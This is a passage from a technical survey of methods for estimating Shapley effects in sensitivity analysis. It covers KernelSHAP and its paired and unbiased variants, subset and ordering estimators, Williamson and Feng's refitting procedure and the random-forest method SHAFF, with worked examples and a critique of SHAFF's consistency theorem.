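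The 95 percent confidence intervals were about 4 percentage points long. They were narrow enough to show that two orientations each had an effect above 20 percent and that three elastic coefficients each had one below 3 percent, but too wide to rank the five inputs with effects between 6 and 8 percent. Some of the smallest estimates were negative. As a check, Iooss and Prieur fixed the three weakest inputs at their means. This reduced the output variance by 5.3 percent, close to the sum of the three inputs' estimated effects, which was about 6 percent.

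Most of the length of those intervals seems to come from simulation noise. If the subset values were exact, the bound in the previous section implies that 10,000 orderings would give an interval at most 1 percentage point long for an effect of 7 percent. The intervals don't account for any error in the fitted Gaussian process, which explained 87 percent of the simulator's variation.

Benoumechiara and Elie-Dit-Cosaque (2018), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with dependent inputs*, studied whether such intervals can be trusted. The usual interval is based on the central limit theorem and the spread of the marginal contributions across orderings. They also tried the bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws m orderings with replacement from those already simulated and recomputes the effects each time, so it needs no new model runs.

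They tested the intervals on a linear model with three independent Gaussian inputs, using 10,000 runs to estimate Var(Y) and repeating the procedure 100 times. At a given budget, inner sample sizes N_i of 3, 9 and 18 gave similar errors. But the share of nominal 90 percent intervals that contained the true value approached 90 percent fastest with N_i = 3, and more slowly when the outer sample size N_o was 3 instead of 1. At a fixed budget, larger samples leave fewer orderings from which to estimate how much the results vary between orderings.

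This linear model is a weak test of how N_o affects the error itself. When the inputs are independent and the model is a plain sum, a variable contributes the same amount in every ordering, so S is zero and N_o makes no difference. However, Benoumechiara and Elie-Dit-Cosaque report the same conclusions for the Ishigami function and for a product of two inputs, where the contributions vary.

Correlation caused a problem that they could not explain. When they gave two of the three inputs a correlation of 0.9 and used all the orderings, the coverage for the total Sobol' indices first rose towards 90 percent and then fell as the budget grew. At a correlation of 0.99, with N_o = 10,000, the true indices of both correlated inputs lay outside the bootstrap distribution. They describe the bias as slight, but even a slight bias will eventually leave the true value outside the interval as the interval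 narrows. The problem also matters for Shapley effects, since the total index of a variable is one of the terms in its Shapley effect.

Benoumechiara and Elie-Dit-Cosaque also measured the error that the weld intervals omit. They drew 300 functions compatible with the available runs from the fitted Gaussian process and recomputed the effects for each. The spread between functions measures the error from replacing the simulator, and the bootstrap measures the sampling error. For a linear model approximated from 10 runs, the approximation caused more error than the sampling. For the Ishigami function approximated from 200 runs, the approximation error was small. Because the approximation was faster to evaluate, they could use a much larger sample, and the overall spread was lower than with a smaller sample from the true function.

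### A cheaper method for independent inputs

Independent inputs make the inner sample unnecessary. Takashi Goda's method, in *A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects*, starts from two independent draws of all the inputs, x and x′. The analyst runs the model at x, then replaces the values in x with those in x′ one variable at a time, in a random order, running the model after each replacement. If the output is f at the start, a just before variable j changes and b just after, the estimated contribution of j to the variance is

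½(f − b)² − ½(f − a)²

This works because the two outputs in each squared difference are computed from the same values of the inputs that have not yet changed and independent values of the rest, so half their mean squared difference is the variance that remains when only the shared inputs are known.

Each ordering takes p+1 runs, so ten inputs need 11 runs per ordering instead of 27. The contributions along an ordering add up to half the squared difference between the outputs at x and x′. The average of this quantity is Var(Y), so the analyst needs no separate sample to estimate the total variance.

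The method cannot be applied directly to dependent inputs, because mixing values from x and x′ may produce a combination that never occurs. Plischke and colleagues used the same squared differences on the Ishigami function. Once they correlated two of its inputs, the estimates no longer matched those from Song and colleagues' algorithm, while estimates from a different formula based on products of outputs still did.

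### Evaluating every subset instead

After evaluating each subset once, Plischke and colleagues compute the part of its value that its smaller subsets do not account for, known as the Möbius inverse:

mob(U) = sum over all subsets B of U of (−1)^(|U|−|B|) × v(B)

The Shapley effect of j is the sum of mob(U)/|U| over all subsets U that contain j, which divides each subset's extra value equally among its members. In the three-variable example, mob(1) is 0.5625 and mob(12) is 0.75 − 0.5625 − 0.5625 = −0.375. The other terms involving X1 are zero, so its effect is 0.5625 − 0.375/2 = 0.375.

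On the Ishigami function with an unused fourth input, this method had a total squared error about 36 times lower than Song and colleagues' algorithm over all orderings, at roughly 15,000 model runs each. The formula does not explain this difference, because Plischke and colleagues' version over all orderings, which used the same evenly spread input points and reused them in the same way, had an equally low error. The formula does save computing time. For a test function with 15 inputs, it finished in about 30 seconds, while the version over orderings processed less than 1 percent of the marginal contributions in that time. However, the calculation still used about 67 million evaluations of the test function, which would be infeasible with a slow simulator.

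Broto and colleagues compared random orderings with their subset method, which estimates the value of every subset once and uses it in all p effects. An estimate made along an ordering is used in only two effects. They tested both methods on a linear model with ten correlated Gaussian inputs and allowed each 54,000 model runs, enough for 2,000 random orderings with N_i = 3. The subset method divided its runs equally between subset sizes, giving each single variable 200 conditional variances and each of the 252 subsets of size five only 8. Over 1,000 repetitions, the subset method had the lower total squared error.

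In the three-variable example, the variance for X1 falls from 0.253/m to 0.146/m, using as many model runs as m orderings would. About a third of the reduction comes from evaluating every subset instead of drawing subsets at random, and the rest comes from making fuller use of each noisy estimate. The number of runs needed for an accuracy of ±0.02 drops from 14,600 to about 8,400.

The subset method also worked well when Broto and colleagues replaced the known input distribution with a sample of 10,000 observations. They used the observations whose known inputs were closest to the required values in place of conditional draws. The total squared error rose only from 0.0059 to 0.0066, or to 0.0074 when they made no new model runs. However, the rate of convergence guaranteed by their theory worsens with each additional known input, so the guarantee is weaker for large problems.

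The subset method, however, requires a minimum number of model runs that becomes very large as p grows. It needs an estimate for each of the 2^p − 2 subsets between the empty and the full set, and each estimate takes at least three runs. The minimum is therefore 3,066 runs for ten inputs, 3.1 million for twenty and 3.2 billion for thirty. A random ordering of thirty inputs takes 87 runs, and the analyst can stop after any number of orderings.

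## Drawing subsets by Shapley weight and fitting a regression

A regression can use each subset value to estimate all p effects, whereas a random ordering uses it to estimate only two. The regression gives each variable a fixed score and predicts a subset's value by adding its members' scores. With the right weights on the subsets, the best-fitting scores are the Shapley effects.

### The regression form

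Call the scores β1 to βp. The analyst chooses them to minimise

sum over U of k(U) × [v(U) − sum of βj over the j in U]²

while keeping their total equal to the value of the full set. The sum runs over every subset except the empty and full ones, with weights

k(U) = (p−1) / (C(p,|U|) × |U| × (p−|U|))

These weights apply to squared errors, so they differ from the target weights w(U), which apply to marginal contributions. Both are highest for the smallest and largest subsets. With ten variables, k(U) is 1/10 for a single variable and 1/700 for a subset of five.

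Charnes and colleagues derived this result in 1988, and Ruiz and colleagues extended it to a family of other weights. According to *On Least Squares Approximations for Shapley Values* (2026), Lundberg and Lee did not know of either work when they rediscovered the result in 2017.

To see why it holds, take two variables i and j. Raising βi slightly and lowering βj by the same amount keeps the total fixed and changes the prediction only for subsets that contain exactly one of the two. At the best fit, no such change can reduce the error. Writing out this condition and simplifying the weights gives

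βi − βj = (1/(p−1)) × sum over S of [v(S with i) − v(S with j)] / C(p−2,|S|)

where S runs over the subsets containing neither variable. The difference in scores is therefore the average advantage of i over j when each joins the same subset, with every subset size counted equally.

The Shapley effects of i and j differ by the same amount. In Sh(i) − Sh(j), the value v(S with i) appears twice, once when i joins S and once as the starting value when j joins S with i. The two target weights add up to 1/((p−1) × C(p−2,|S|)), the weight in the formula above. The scores and the Shapley effects have the same differences between variables and the same total, so they are equal.

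In the three-variable example, all six weights are 1/3. The advantage of X1 over X3 is 0.5625 − 0.25 = 0.3125 when nothing else is known and 0.75 − 0.8125 = −0.0625 when X2 is known, so the average advantage is 0.125. X1 and X2 have equal scores by symmetry. Since the three scores sum to 1, they are 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25, as before. The fit is far from perfect. It predicts 0.375 for {X1}, whose value is 0.5625, and its predictions for three other subsets are also off by 0.1875.

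### KernelSHAP

The exact regression still needs every subset value. Lundberg and Lee's algorithm, KernelSHAP, fits it to a sample:

1. Evaluate the full set.
2. Draw K subsets with probabilities proportional to k(U), and evaluate v for each.
3. Find the scores that minimise the plain sum of squared errors over the draws, subject to the fixed total.

Step 3 needs no weights because the subsets are already drawn in proportion to their Shapley weights. For any other sampling distribution q, *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) multiplies each squared error by the importance weight k(U)/q(U). SHAFF fits the same constrained regression to subsets found in a random forest. KernelSHAP draws subsets of size s with probability proportional to 1/(s × (p−s)), so with 30 variables, 26 percent of the draws contain either one variable or 29. Other methods spread the draws more evenly over subset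 sizes.

The potential gain is large. With 30 variables, 500 evaluations are enough for about 17 random orderings, so each estimated effect is an average of 17 marginal contributions, whereas the regression uses all 500 values for every effect. But reusing single subset values can also raise the variance, as the three-variable example showed earlier. Whether the regression avoids this problem depends on how the analyst solves the regression.

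### The unbiased version and its higher variance

The regression solution depends on two averages over the draws. The first is a table of how often each pair of variables appears together in a subset. The second is a list with one entry per variable, the average of v(U) over all draws, counting v(U) as zero when U does not contain the variable. KernelSHAP estimates both from the sample. Covert and Lee (2021) observed in *Improving KernelSHAP* that the table does not depend on v, so the analyst can compute it exactly. On average, each variable appears in half the draws, and all pairs appear equally often, in one draw out of six when p = 3.

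Their unbiased KernelSHAP uses the exact table and estimates only the list. The solution is a linear function of the list, so the estimated effects are right on average. *On Least Squares Approximations for Shapley Values* proves that this is ordinary importance sampling applied to the sum

Sh(j) = v(full set)/p + sum over U of c(U) × v(U)

where c(U) is 1/(|U| × C(p,|U|)) if U contains j and −1/((p−|U|) × C(p,|U|)) if it does not.

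In Covert and Lee's experiments, removing the bias made the estimates less accurate for a given number of samples. They estimated SHAP values for 100 predictions from each of three data sets, using 256 draws and repeating each estimate 100 times. The bias of the original KernelSHAP was zero to four decimal places. Its variance was 0.0007 on census data, against 0.0208 for the unbiased version, and 0.0002 on German credit data, against 0.2561. To reach the same accuracy, the unbiased version needed 24 to 36 times as many samples on three of four data sets, and about 1,270 times as many on the credit data.

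The reason is that the error of unbiased KernelSHAP depends on the subset values themselves, whereas in large samples the error of the original version depends only on the residuals, which are the differences between the subset values and the fitted sums. The fitted scores therefore act as a surrogate that removes the additive part of v, even though the analyst never explicitly subtracts one.

Suppose again that Y is the sum of 20 independent inputs with equal variances. Every residual is zero, so KernelSHAP gives the exact effects as soon as the draws determine the scores, which takes at least 19 different subsets. The unbiased version has a variance of 2.19 per draw. After 1,000 draws, its standard error is 0.047, almost as large as the 0.05 effect it estimates.

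Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, point out that the original KernelSHAP cannot strictly be called unbiased, because there is always some chance that the draws do not determine the scores. In the three-variable example, this happens when every draw is one particular subset or its complement. With ten draws, the chance is about 1 in 20,000, so the objection matters little in practice.

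### Deciding when to stop

Covert and Lee also give a rule for choosing K during the run. The analyst stops when the largest standard error among the p estimates falls below a fraction t, such as 0.01, of the gap between the largest and smallest estimates. A formula gives the standard errors for the unbiased version. For the original version, the analyst computes estimates from each batch of m draws, takes their variance across batches, and multiplies it by m/K.

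The same quantities forecast the number of draws:

K = (largest standard deviation per draw / gap)² / t²

In tests on SHAP values, Shapley effects and SAGE, the forecasts were too high at first and became more accurate as the draws accumulated.

Because the threshold is relative to the gap, the rule can require a very large number of draws when the effects are similar. In the three-variable example, the gap is 0.125 and the standard deviation per draw for X1 is 0.242, so t = 0.01 requires 37,500 draws. About 560 would put the estimate within ±0.02. If all the effects were equal, the gap between the estimates would be only noise and would shrink as fast as the standard errors, so the rule would almost never end the run. An analyst who needs a given absolute accuracy should use an absolute threshold instead.

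The batch method relies on the variance falling in proportion to 1/K. Covert and Lee found this in their experiments but could not prove it for the original KernelSHAP. Mayer and Wüthrich proved it for large samples and gave a formula for the variance that can be estimated from the draws. They tested the formula on a four-variable function, the exponential of a weighted sum, with 1,000 repetitions at each sample size. It closely matched the observed spread even at the smallest size, 256 draws.

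### One observation for each subset

For Shapley effects, a single evaluation of v(U) can itself be an average over a whole data set. Covert and Lee avoid computing that average for every draw. The explained variance can be written as

v(U) = 1 − E[(Y − E[Y|X_U])²] / Var(Y)

so each observation provides its own noisy version of v(U), based on its squared prediction error. They draw one random observation along with each random subset and let the regression average over both. This follows the same logic as drawing many orderings with few model runs for each.

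On a bank marketing data set, the estimators that averaged over the whole data set for every subset were too slow to run to convergence. The fastest estimator drew single observations and evaluated each subset together with its complement. These experiments measured only speed. Covert and Lee used the interventional shortcut and replaced squared error with a classification loss, so the results were not strictly Shapley effects.

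### Why pairing each subset with its complement helps

Paired sampling evaluates the complement of each drawn subset as well as the subset itself. When Covert and Lee added it to KernelSHAP, the number of samples needed for a given accuracy fell by a factor of 2.5 to 14 on four data sets, averaging about 9. If each pair counts as one sample, as in their pseudocode, the reduction factors for evaluations are half as large.

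The explanation starts from the Shapley formula. If U contains j, the coefficient of v(U) in Sh(j) is 1/(p × C(p−1,|U|−1)). The complement of U does not contain j, and its value has the same coefficient with a minus sign. The formula therefore reduces to

Sh(j) = sum over all U containing j of [v(U) − v(complement of U)] / (p × C(p−1,|U|−1))

Shapley effects depend only on the differences in value between subsets and their complements. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) splits the value function into an odd part, half the difference between v(U) and the value of U's complement, and an even part, half their sum. The even part has no influence on any Shapley effect, but in a regression on unpaired draws it acts like noise that has to average out. The paper proves that with paired draws the regression separates into one fit to the odd part and another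 to the even part, so variation in the even part no longer affects the estimates.

For explained variance, the even part reflects shared information and interactions between a subset and its complement. If the two groups share information, their values sum to more than the value of the full set. If they interact, the values can sum to less. The error that pairing reduces therefore comes from correlations and interactions between the two groups.

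In the three-variable example, pairing removes the error completely. The subset {X1} has value 0.5625 and its complement has value 0.8125, so X1 adds 0.5625 when it joins first and 1 − 0.8125 = 0.1875 when it joins last. The average of these, 0.375, is its Shapley effect. The same calculation for X3 gives (0.25 + 1 − 0.75)/2 = 0.25. The three effects sum to 1, which determines the effect of X2.

Mayer and Wüthrich prove that this works when the value function consists only of terms for single variables and pairs. Any p−1 pairs of subsets that determine the scores then give the exact effects, so 30 variables need 58 evaluations plus the full set. A single random ordering and its reverse also suffice. In *PolySHAP*, Fumagalli and colleagues show more generally that paired KernelSHAP always gives the same estimates as a regression with an additional term for every pair of variables. Pairing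 avoids fitting those extra coefficients, of which there are 435 with 30 variables.

The estimates are no longer exact when three variables interact. If Y is the product of three independent inputs with mean zero, every subset except the full set has value 0, and each effect is 1/3. But the pairs based on {X1} and {X2} give estimates of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.

The table compares the methods for X1 in the original three-variable example. It counts every draw as a new evaluation and leaves out the full set. The KernelSHAP figures are for large samples.

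| Method | Variance × number of evaluations | Evaluations for ±0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Random orderings | 0.070 | about 680 |
| Unbiased KernelSHAP | 0.916 | about 8,800 |
| Unbiased KernelSHAP, paired | 0.090 | about 870 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.059 | about 560 |
| KernelSHAP, paired | 0 | 4, if the two pairs differ |

### When pairing does not pay

A pair takes two evaluations, so n pairs should be compared with 2n single draws. Covert and Lee give a condition under which pairing does not increase the variance of the unbiased version in this comparison. Each draw U gives a vector with v(U) in the entries for the variables in U and zero elsewhere, and the complement of U gives a corresponding vector. The condition is that the covariance matrix between the two vectors is negative semidefinite, which means that any weighted sum of one vector's entries has zero or negative covariance with the same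 weighted sum of the other's. They could not show that this holds for every value function.

The part of the condition that matters for Shapley effects always holds. The estimate of an effect combines the entries of the list with coefficients that sum to zero. The gain from pairing is then a square plus the average of v(U) × v(complement) × another square. Since the explained variance v is never negative, the gain is never negative either.

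The original KernelSHAP has no such guarantee. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that its large-sample variance with n pairs is never larger than with n single draws, but the pairs use twice as many evaluations. In their formulas, the variance from single draws has two components, one from the odd part of the residuals and one from the even part. With the same number of evaluations, pairing removes the even component but doubles the odd one, because there are only half as many independent draws. Pairing therefore reduces the variance only if the even component is the larger of the two.

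In the majority vote described earlier, pairing doubles the variance for the same number of evaluations. Exactly one of a subset and its complement contains more than half the voters, so the first value determines the second, and evaluating both adds no information. Fumagalli and colleagues also warn that pairing is not guaranteed to help. In their tests on single predictions with 10,000 evaluations, however, pairing made their estimator more accurate on every data set. Pairing seems a sensible default for correlated or interacting inputs.

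The choice between paired KernelSHAP and paired orderings is less clear. In a ten-variable test by Mayer and Wüthrich, a paired ordering gave a smaller error than a pair of subsets, but it needed 20 evaluations instead of 2. With the same number of evaluations, paired KernelSHAP was more accurate. Orderings have an advantage when the value function is a sum of separate functions for separate groups of variables, because every ordering gives the exact total for each group. In a five-variable example, two variables formed a group and interacted only with each other. One ordering and its reverse gave the first variable's exact value, −0.8153, whereas paired KernelSHAP with 100 draws gave −0.8593. The same two orderings were badly wrong about the other three variables, giving one of them 1.48 instead of 0.60.

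### Refitting a model for every subset

All of these methods take v(U) as given or as something the analyst can compute from an existing model. Williamson and Feng use the regression to estimate importance in the population from which the data came, so v(U) has to measure how well the variables in U can predict the output, whatever model the analyst prefers. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Draw K = γn subsets, where n is the number of observations and γ is a constant of at least 1.
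2. For each different subset drawn, fit a new prediction model that uses only the variables in U.
3. Estimate v(U) from the model's predictions for observations left out of the fitting. With five-fold cross-fitting, each fifth of the data takes its turn as the part left out.
4. Solve the constrained regression, counting each subset as often as it was drawn.

The method also works with measures of predictive accuracy other than explained variance. Estimated effects can be negative even though true effects cannot. Williamson and Feng report that negative estimates are close to zero in practice, with confidence intervals that include zero.

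The choice of K follows from the two-part variance A/n + B/K. If K = γn, this becomes (A + B/γ)/n, so both errors shrink at the same rate as the data grow. The subset error would eventually dominate if K were fixed, while the extra models would bring little gain if K grew faster than n. If A and B are equal, raising γ from 2 to 4 doubles the number of draws but shortens the confidence intervals by only 9 percent.

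The intervals account for error from both the finite data and the sampling of subsets. Williamson and Feng estimate A from the influence of each observation on the estimated effects, and B from the residuals of the regression over the sampled subsets. A 95 percent interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of (A/n + B/K). The theory requires the error of each fitted model to shrink faster than n^(−1/4), which rules out some slowly converging methods.

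When a variable's true effect is zero, A is also zero, and the estimated variance tends to zero as K grows. A test based on this variance would declare too many irrelevant variables important. Williamson and Feng therefore split the data in two. They add the estimated effect and the estimated value of the empty subset from one part, then subtract a separate estimate of the empty subset's value from the other part. The test statistic then keeps some sampling error even when the true effect is zero. The analyst can also test whether an effect exceeds a chosen threshold instead of zero.

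Williamson and Feng checked the procedure on simulated data with 200 Gaussian variables. Three variables and noise determined the output, and the true effects of the three were about 0.19, 0.29 and 0.23. Four more variables were correlated with those three and had effects between about 0 and 0.04. The other 193 were irrelevant. They generated 1,000 data sets at each of five sample sizes n, from 500 to 4,000 observations. For each data set, they drew K = 2n subsets and fitted boosted trees, which build a prediction from many small decision trees.

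The share of 95 percent intervals containing the true effect rose to the intended level as n increased. The test almost always detected the three direct variables and rejected an irrelevant one at the intended rate, but it often missed the four correlated variables, especially in small samples. Boosted trees may not meet the convergence condition, so the results suggest that it need hold only approximately.

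The intensive-care study used 4,000 records with 37 variables and measured accuracy by how well a model ranked patients who died above those who survived. It ran the analysis once with boosted trees and once with neural networks. Each run took two hours, compared with about 20 hours for KernelSHAP. A standard score of a patient's level of consciousness was the most important measurement both times, although its average ranked highest with the trees and its maximum with the networks. The two rankings of all the variables had a correlation of 0.71, compared with 0.37 for rankings based on mean absolute SHAP values.

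Each analysis fitted models for only 119 different subsets, which corresponds to roughly 125 draws from the sampling law. This is far fewer than the K of at least n that Williamson and Feng's theory recommends. The subset error B/K would be 32 times as large as with K = n, which may be one reason the confidence intervals in this study were wide. Williamson and Feng attribute such low numbers of subsets to the sampling law, which often draws the same very small or very large subsets, but with 37 variables, 4,000 draws would still contain about 3,000 different subsets.

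## Drawing subsets found in a random forest

SHAFF, which Bénard and colleagues presented at a statistics conference in 2022, takes both its subsets of variables and their values from a single random forest, so the analyst fits one model instead of hundreds. It uses the same regression as the previous section, but draws the subsets that occur most often in the forest's trees.

### Trees, forests and out-of-bag data

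A decision tree predicts an output by sorting observations into groups. It first splits all the observations at a threshold of one variable, for example into patients under 60 and patients 60 or over. It then splits each group again, usually on other variables, until the groups are small. The final groups are called leaves, and the tree predicts the output for a new case by taking the average output in its leaf. A path is the series of splits from the top of the tree, called the root, down to a group.

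In *Explainability via tree-based methods*, Scornet (2025) explains that the algorithm chooses a split by comparing variables and thresholds one at a time and keeping the combination that leaves the least variance of the output within the two new groups.

A random forest averages the predictions of M such trees. The algorithm grows each tree on a random resample of the n observations and searches only a random selection of the variables for each split, usually a third of them when the output is numeric. Resampling with replacement leaves out about 37 percent of the observations for each tree. The analyst can test the tree on these out-of-bag data because they were not used to grow it.

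### The algorithm

SHAFF has six steps:

1. Grow a forest of M trees.
2. Count how often each subset of variables occurs along the paths of the trees.
3. Scale the counts to sum to 1, leaving out the empty and full sets. The result is the sampling law q(U).
4. Draw K subsets from q, typically a few hundred, and add the complement of each.
5. Estimate v(U) for all these subsets from the same forest.
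6. Fit the constrained regression, multiplying each squared error by k(U)/q(U), where k(U) is the regression weight defined in the previous section.

Bénard and colleagues illustrate the counting with ten variables. Suppose the root splits on variable 5, the next group on the path on variable 3, and the one after that on variable 2. The path contains the subsets {5}, {3,5} and {2,3,5}, which are the variables used after one, two and three splits. It does not contain {3}, {2} or {2,3}, which can occur only on a path that starts with a different variable.

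The same four researchers had already used path frequencies in SIRUS, a method that extracts simple prediction rules from a forest. SIRUS selects the paths that recur in many trees because, according to Scornet's slides, frequent paths reflect strong and robust patterns in the data. It keeps the thresholds and directions of the splits as well as the variables, while SHAFF uses only the variables.

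In slides from January 2025, Bénard and colleagues give the function to be minimised but omit the constraint on the total of the scores, which the regression needs. In the three-variable example, minimising the error over all six subsets without this constraint gives scores of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.325, each 0.075 above the true Shapley effect.

### Subset values from a projected forest

Step 5 requires the best prediction of Y from the variables in U alone, but the forest predicts from all p variables. Bénard and colleagues solve this with what they call a projected forest, which ignores every split on a variable outside U.

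Suppose a tree splits first on X2 at 0.5, then splits the group below 0.5 on X1 at 0.3 and the group above on X1 at 0.7. If U contains only X1, the algorithm sends a case with X1 = 0.1 down both branches of the root, because X2 is outside U. The case lands in two leaves, one for X1 below 0.3 and one for X1 below 0.7. Each training observation also lands in two leaves by the same rule. The prediction is the average output of the training observations that share both leaves with the case, which are all those with X1 below 0.3, whatever their value of X2. The tree's four leaves thus become three intervals of X1, with boundaries at 0.3 and 0.7.

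TreeSHAP, a popular program for computing SHAP values from trees, has a version that also follows both branches. But this version averages the predictions of the leaves it reaches, weighting each branch by its share of the training data. The difference can be large when inputs are dependent. Suppose that X1 and X2 are nearly identical and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that Y = X2. The two leaves then predict about 0.15 and 0.6, and TreeSHAP returns 0.375 for the case with X1 = 0.1. The projected forest returns 0.15, much closer to the correct value of 0.1. TreeSHAP's value is too high because it includes the second leaf, where all observations have X1 above 0.5, far from 0.1.

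In the GitHub discussion *TreeSHAP for conditional expectations of variable subsets*, an outside user wrote a simple version of the idea and fitted 400 trees to 2,000 observations of seven correlated variables. The predictions for 100 test points on all 128 subsets generally agreed well with near-exact values, with some noise at the extremes.

The intersection of many leaves may contain very few observations to average. The algorithm therefore works down each tree one level at a time and stops before the intersection becomes too small. This may reduce precision when U is large. In a later comparison, the GitHub user found that the projected forest outperformed another tree-based estimator until the subsets became large. The user suspected that the minimum intersection size was the cause but did not confirm it. The result matters for SHAFF because small subsets have large complements.

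To estimate v(U), the value of a subset U, SHAFF predicts each observation using only the trees for which it was out of bag. The estimate is 1 minus the ratio of these predictions' average squared error to the variance of Y. Any error in the forest counts as unexplained variance, so with limited data the estimates tend to be too low, and drawing more subsets does not correct this.

### Why hundreds of subsets are affordable

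The whole procedure runs in O(MKn log n) time because, for each subset and each tree, it passes n observations through roughly log n levels. The number of variables does not appear in the formula, although a problem with more variables may need a larger K.

In their experiments, Bénard and colleagues used 500 trees, 3,000 observations and K = 500. Including complements, this gives up to 1,000 subsets and about 18 billion elementary steps, which a desktop computer can do in minutes.

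Growing a new forest for every subset, as Williamson and Feng's procedure does, would take much longer because the algorithm would have to search for the best split at every node. To do this, it would sort the observations by each candidate variable at each level of the tree. With 15 variables, a subset and its complement each have 7.5 members on average, so a split considers two or three candidates. By the same rough count, refitting would take about 30 times as many steps.

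### Which subsets the forest favours

Because the algorithm keeps the split that reduces the variance most, influential variables tend to appear often and near the root. The second split on a path is the best one given the first, so variables that interact tend to appear together. The sampling law therefore gives higher probability to subsets that predict the output well.

Subsets found in a random forest may not be the best ones to draw. According to Liu and colleagues, the sampling law with the lowest leading error gives each subset a probability proportional to its target weight times its residual. This law favors subsets when the sum of their members' scores fits their value badly, but a subset that predicts well may fit perfectly. For example, suppose Y is the product of two independent inputs with mean zero, X1 and X2, and a third input is irrelevant. The scores are then 0.5, 0.5 and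 0, which add up to the true value of 1 for {X1, X2}. Only subsets that contain just one of X1 and X2 have errors, each of 0.5.

Pairing also reduces the benefit of a good sampling law. As the previous section explained, paired draws give exact effects when the value function has only terms for single variables and pairs, as long as the draws determine the scores. The choice of subsets therefore matters mainly when the value function has terms for three or more variables, and a forest may miss such terms in two situations.

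The first arises when variables matter only jointly. Suppose there are 30 variables, and Y is the product of three independent inputs, each distributed symmetrically around zero. Splitting on one or two of the three does not help predict Y until the tree also splits on the third, so the first two choices are close to arbitrary. If each split considers ten variables, the chance that a path starts with the three relevant ones is about 3/30 × 2/30 × 1/3, or 0.2 percent. If Y were the sum of the three inputs instead, the chance would be about 13 percent. The chance for the product is probably even lower than 0.2 percent, because when no split is useful, a tree tends to cut off a few observations at the edge of a variable's range, which does little to make the next split useful.

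Missing the right subsets can cause considerable errors in the estimates. If the sample consisted only of the 30 single variables and their complements, the regression would give each of the three inputs an effect of 0.48 instead of 0.33, and each of the other 27 an effect slightly below zero.

Variables that can substitute for one another cause the other difficulty. Scornet gives the example of an output equal to X1, where X1 is a function of nine other variables. In a smaller case, let Y = X1 and let X2 and X3 be slightly noisy copies of X1. The true effects are all close to 1/3. If every split considered all the variables, X1 would always be chosen, and the sample would contain {X1} and its complement but never {X2} or {X3}. The regression would then estimate an effect of about 0.5 for X1 and a combined 0.5 for the two copies. Selecting candidates at random reduces this problem, since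 X2 and X3 can be chosen when X1 is not among the variables considered. An analyst who expects near-duplicates should therefore keep the number of candidates per split low.

With many variables, the forest can't contain most of the subsets. Each split adds at most one subset to the list, so 500 trees grown on 3,000 observations contain fewer than 1.5 million different subsets. That is plenty for 15 variables, which have 32,766 subsets between the empty and the full set. But 100 variables have 75 million subsets of size five alone. The subsets of sizes 5 to 95 carry 59 percent of the total regression weight, and the forest can contain only a tiny fraction of them.

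The support condition then fails badly, and SHAFF in effect fits the regression to whatever subsets the forest contains. If the value function is close to a sum of scores, this still gives the right answer as long as the subsets are varied enough. With 100 variables, SHAFF seems to depend more on the value function being close to such a sum than on the sampling law.

### What the consistency theorem proves

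Bénard and colleagues prove that SHAFF is consistent, meaning that its estimates converge in probability to the true Shapley effects as the data grow. The theorem allows for dependent inputs and has four assumptions:

- **The data.** The output is a continuous function of the inputs plus well-behaved noise. The inputs lie between 0 and 1, with a joint density that is bounded and stays above some positive constant.
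- **The splits.** Each split leaves at least a fixed fraction of the observations on either side. With a small probability, a split considers only one variable, chosen at random.
- **The trees.** Trees grow on subsamples drawn without replacement. The number of leaves t increases with the subsample size a, but slowly enough that 2^t × (log a)^9 / a tends to zero.
- **The numbers of trees and draws.** M tends to infinity and nM/K tends to zero.

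The proof has three lemmas. The first shows that the probability of any given subset occurring in the forest tends to 1. This support condition holds because the occasional random split means that even a useless variable will sometimes appear on a path. The second lemma shows that the projected forest's estimate of v(U) converges to the true value for every U. The third shows that the average weighted squared error over the sampled subsets converges to the same average over all subsets. The Shapley effects are the scores that minimise the average over all subsets under the constraint on the total.

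The requirement that nM/K tends to zero comes from the third lemma. A forest has at most about nM splits, so a subset that occurs only once may have a frequency as low as 1/(nM), and its squared error is then multiplied by nM times k(U). The proof covers this worst case with a variance bound proportional to nM/K.

In the experiments, nM is 3,000 × 500 = 1.5 million and K is 500, so nM/K is 3,000. To bring the ratio down to 0.01, K would have to be 150 million. With 15 variables, evaluating all 32,766 subsets would take far less computation. The theorem therefore does not justify drawing only a few hundred subsets. It does not rule out the practice either, because its condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, and most of the subsets drawn are much more frequent than the worst case. Measured errors are needed to justify using a few hundred draws.

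The assumption about the trees is also unrealistic. It requires the number of leaves to grow more slowly than the logarithm of the subsample size, presumably because intersecting t leaves can divide the input space into up to 2^t pieces. The base-2 logarithm of 2,000 is about 11, but a tree grown in the usual way on 2,000 observations has hundreds of leaves.

The paper's test cases don't meet the first assumption either. They use correlated Gaussian inputs, whose joint density falls to zero in some corners even after each input is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. One test adds exact copies of a variable, so the inputs have no joint density, and another uses a function with jumps. Forests often work well even when the conditions of the theorems about them aren't met, so this is more a gap in the theory than a reason to doubt the results.

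The second lemma seems to be the most useful part of the theory. Its result about the subset values does not depend on how the analyst chooses the subsets, so it would also support using the projected forest with a different sampling law.

### How to weight the complements

The published formula divides the squared error of each selected subset by that subset's own frequency q(U). This is correct for subsets drawn independently from q, and the proof of the third lemma treats the selected subsets as independent draws. But the complements enter the sample because their partners were drawn, not through draws of their own from q.

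The most obvious problem is division by zero. With 15 variables, the complement of {5} has 14 members and can occur in the forest only if some path splits on 14 different variables. But a balanced tree that divides 3,000 observations into leaves of about five has paths of only nine or ten splits. Single variables are among the subsets a forest contains most often, so their complements will probably often have a frequency of zero.

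A less visible problem remains when both frequencies are positive. Write C for the complement of U. The subset U enters the sample whenever the algorithm draws either U or C, which happens with probability q(U) + q(C). If its squared error is divided by q(U) each time, its average weight is

k(U) × [q(U) + q(C)] / q(U)

and not k(U). The rarer member of each pair gets too much weight, and more draws do not remove the error. The formula is harmless only if q(U) = q(C) for every pair, since all the weights are then doubled. *Adalina* (2026), a paper on another Shapley estimator, assumes a symmetry of this kind in its theorem on paired sampling, where subsets of size s must be as likely as subsets of size p − s. A forest produces nothing like this symmetry, because its paths start with a single variable and rarely reach p − 1.

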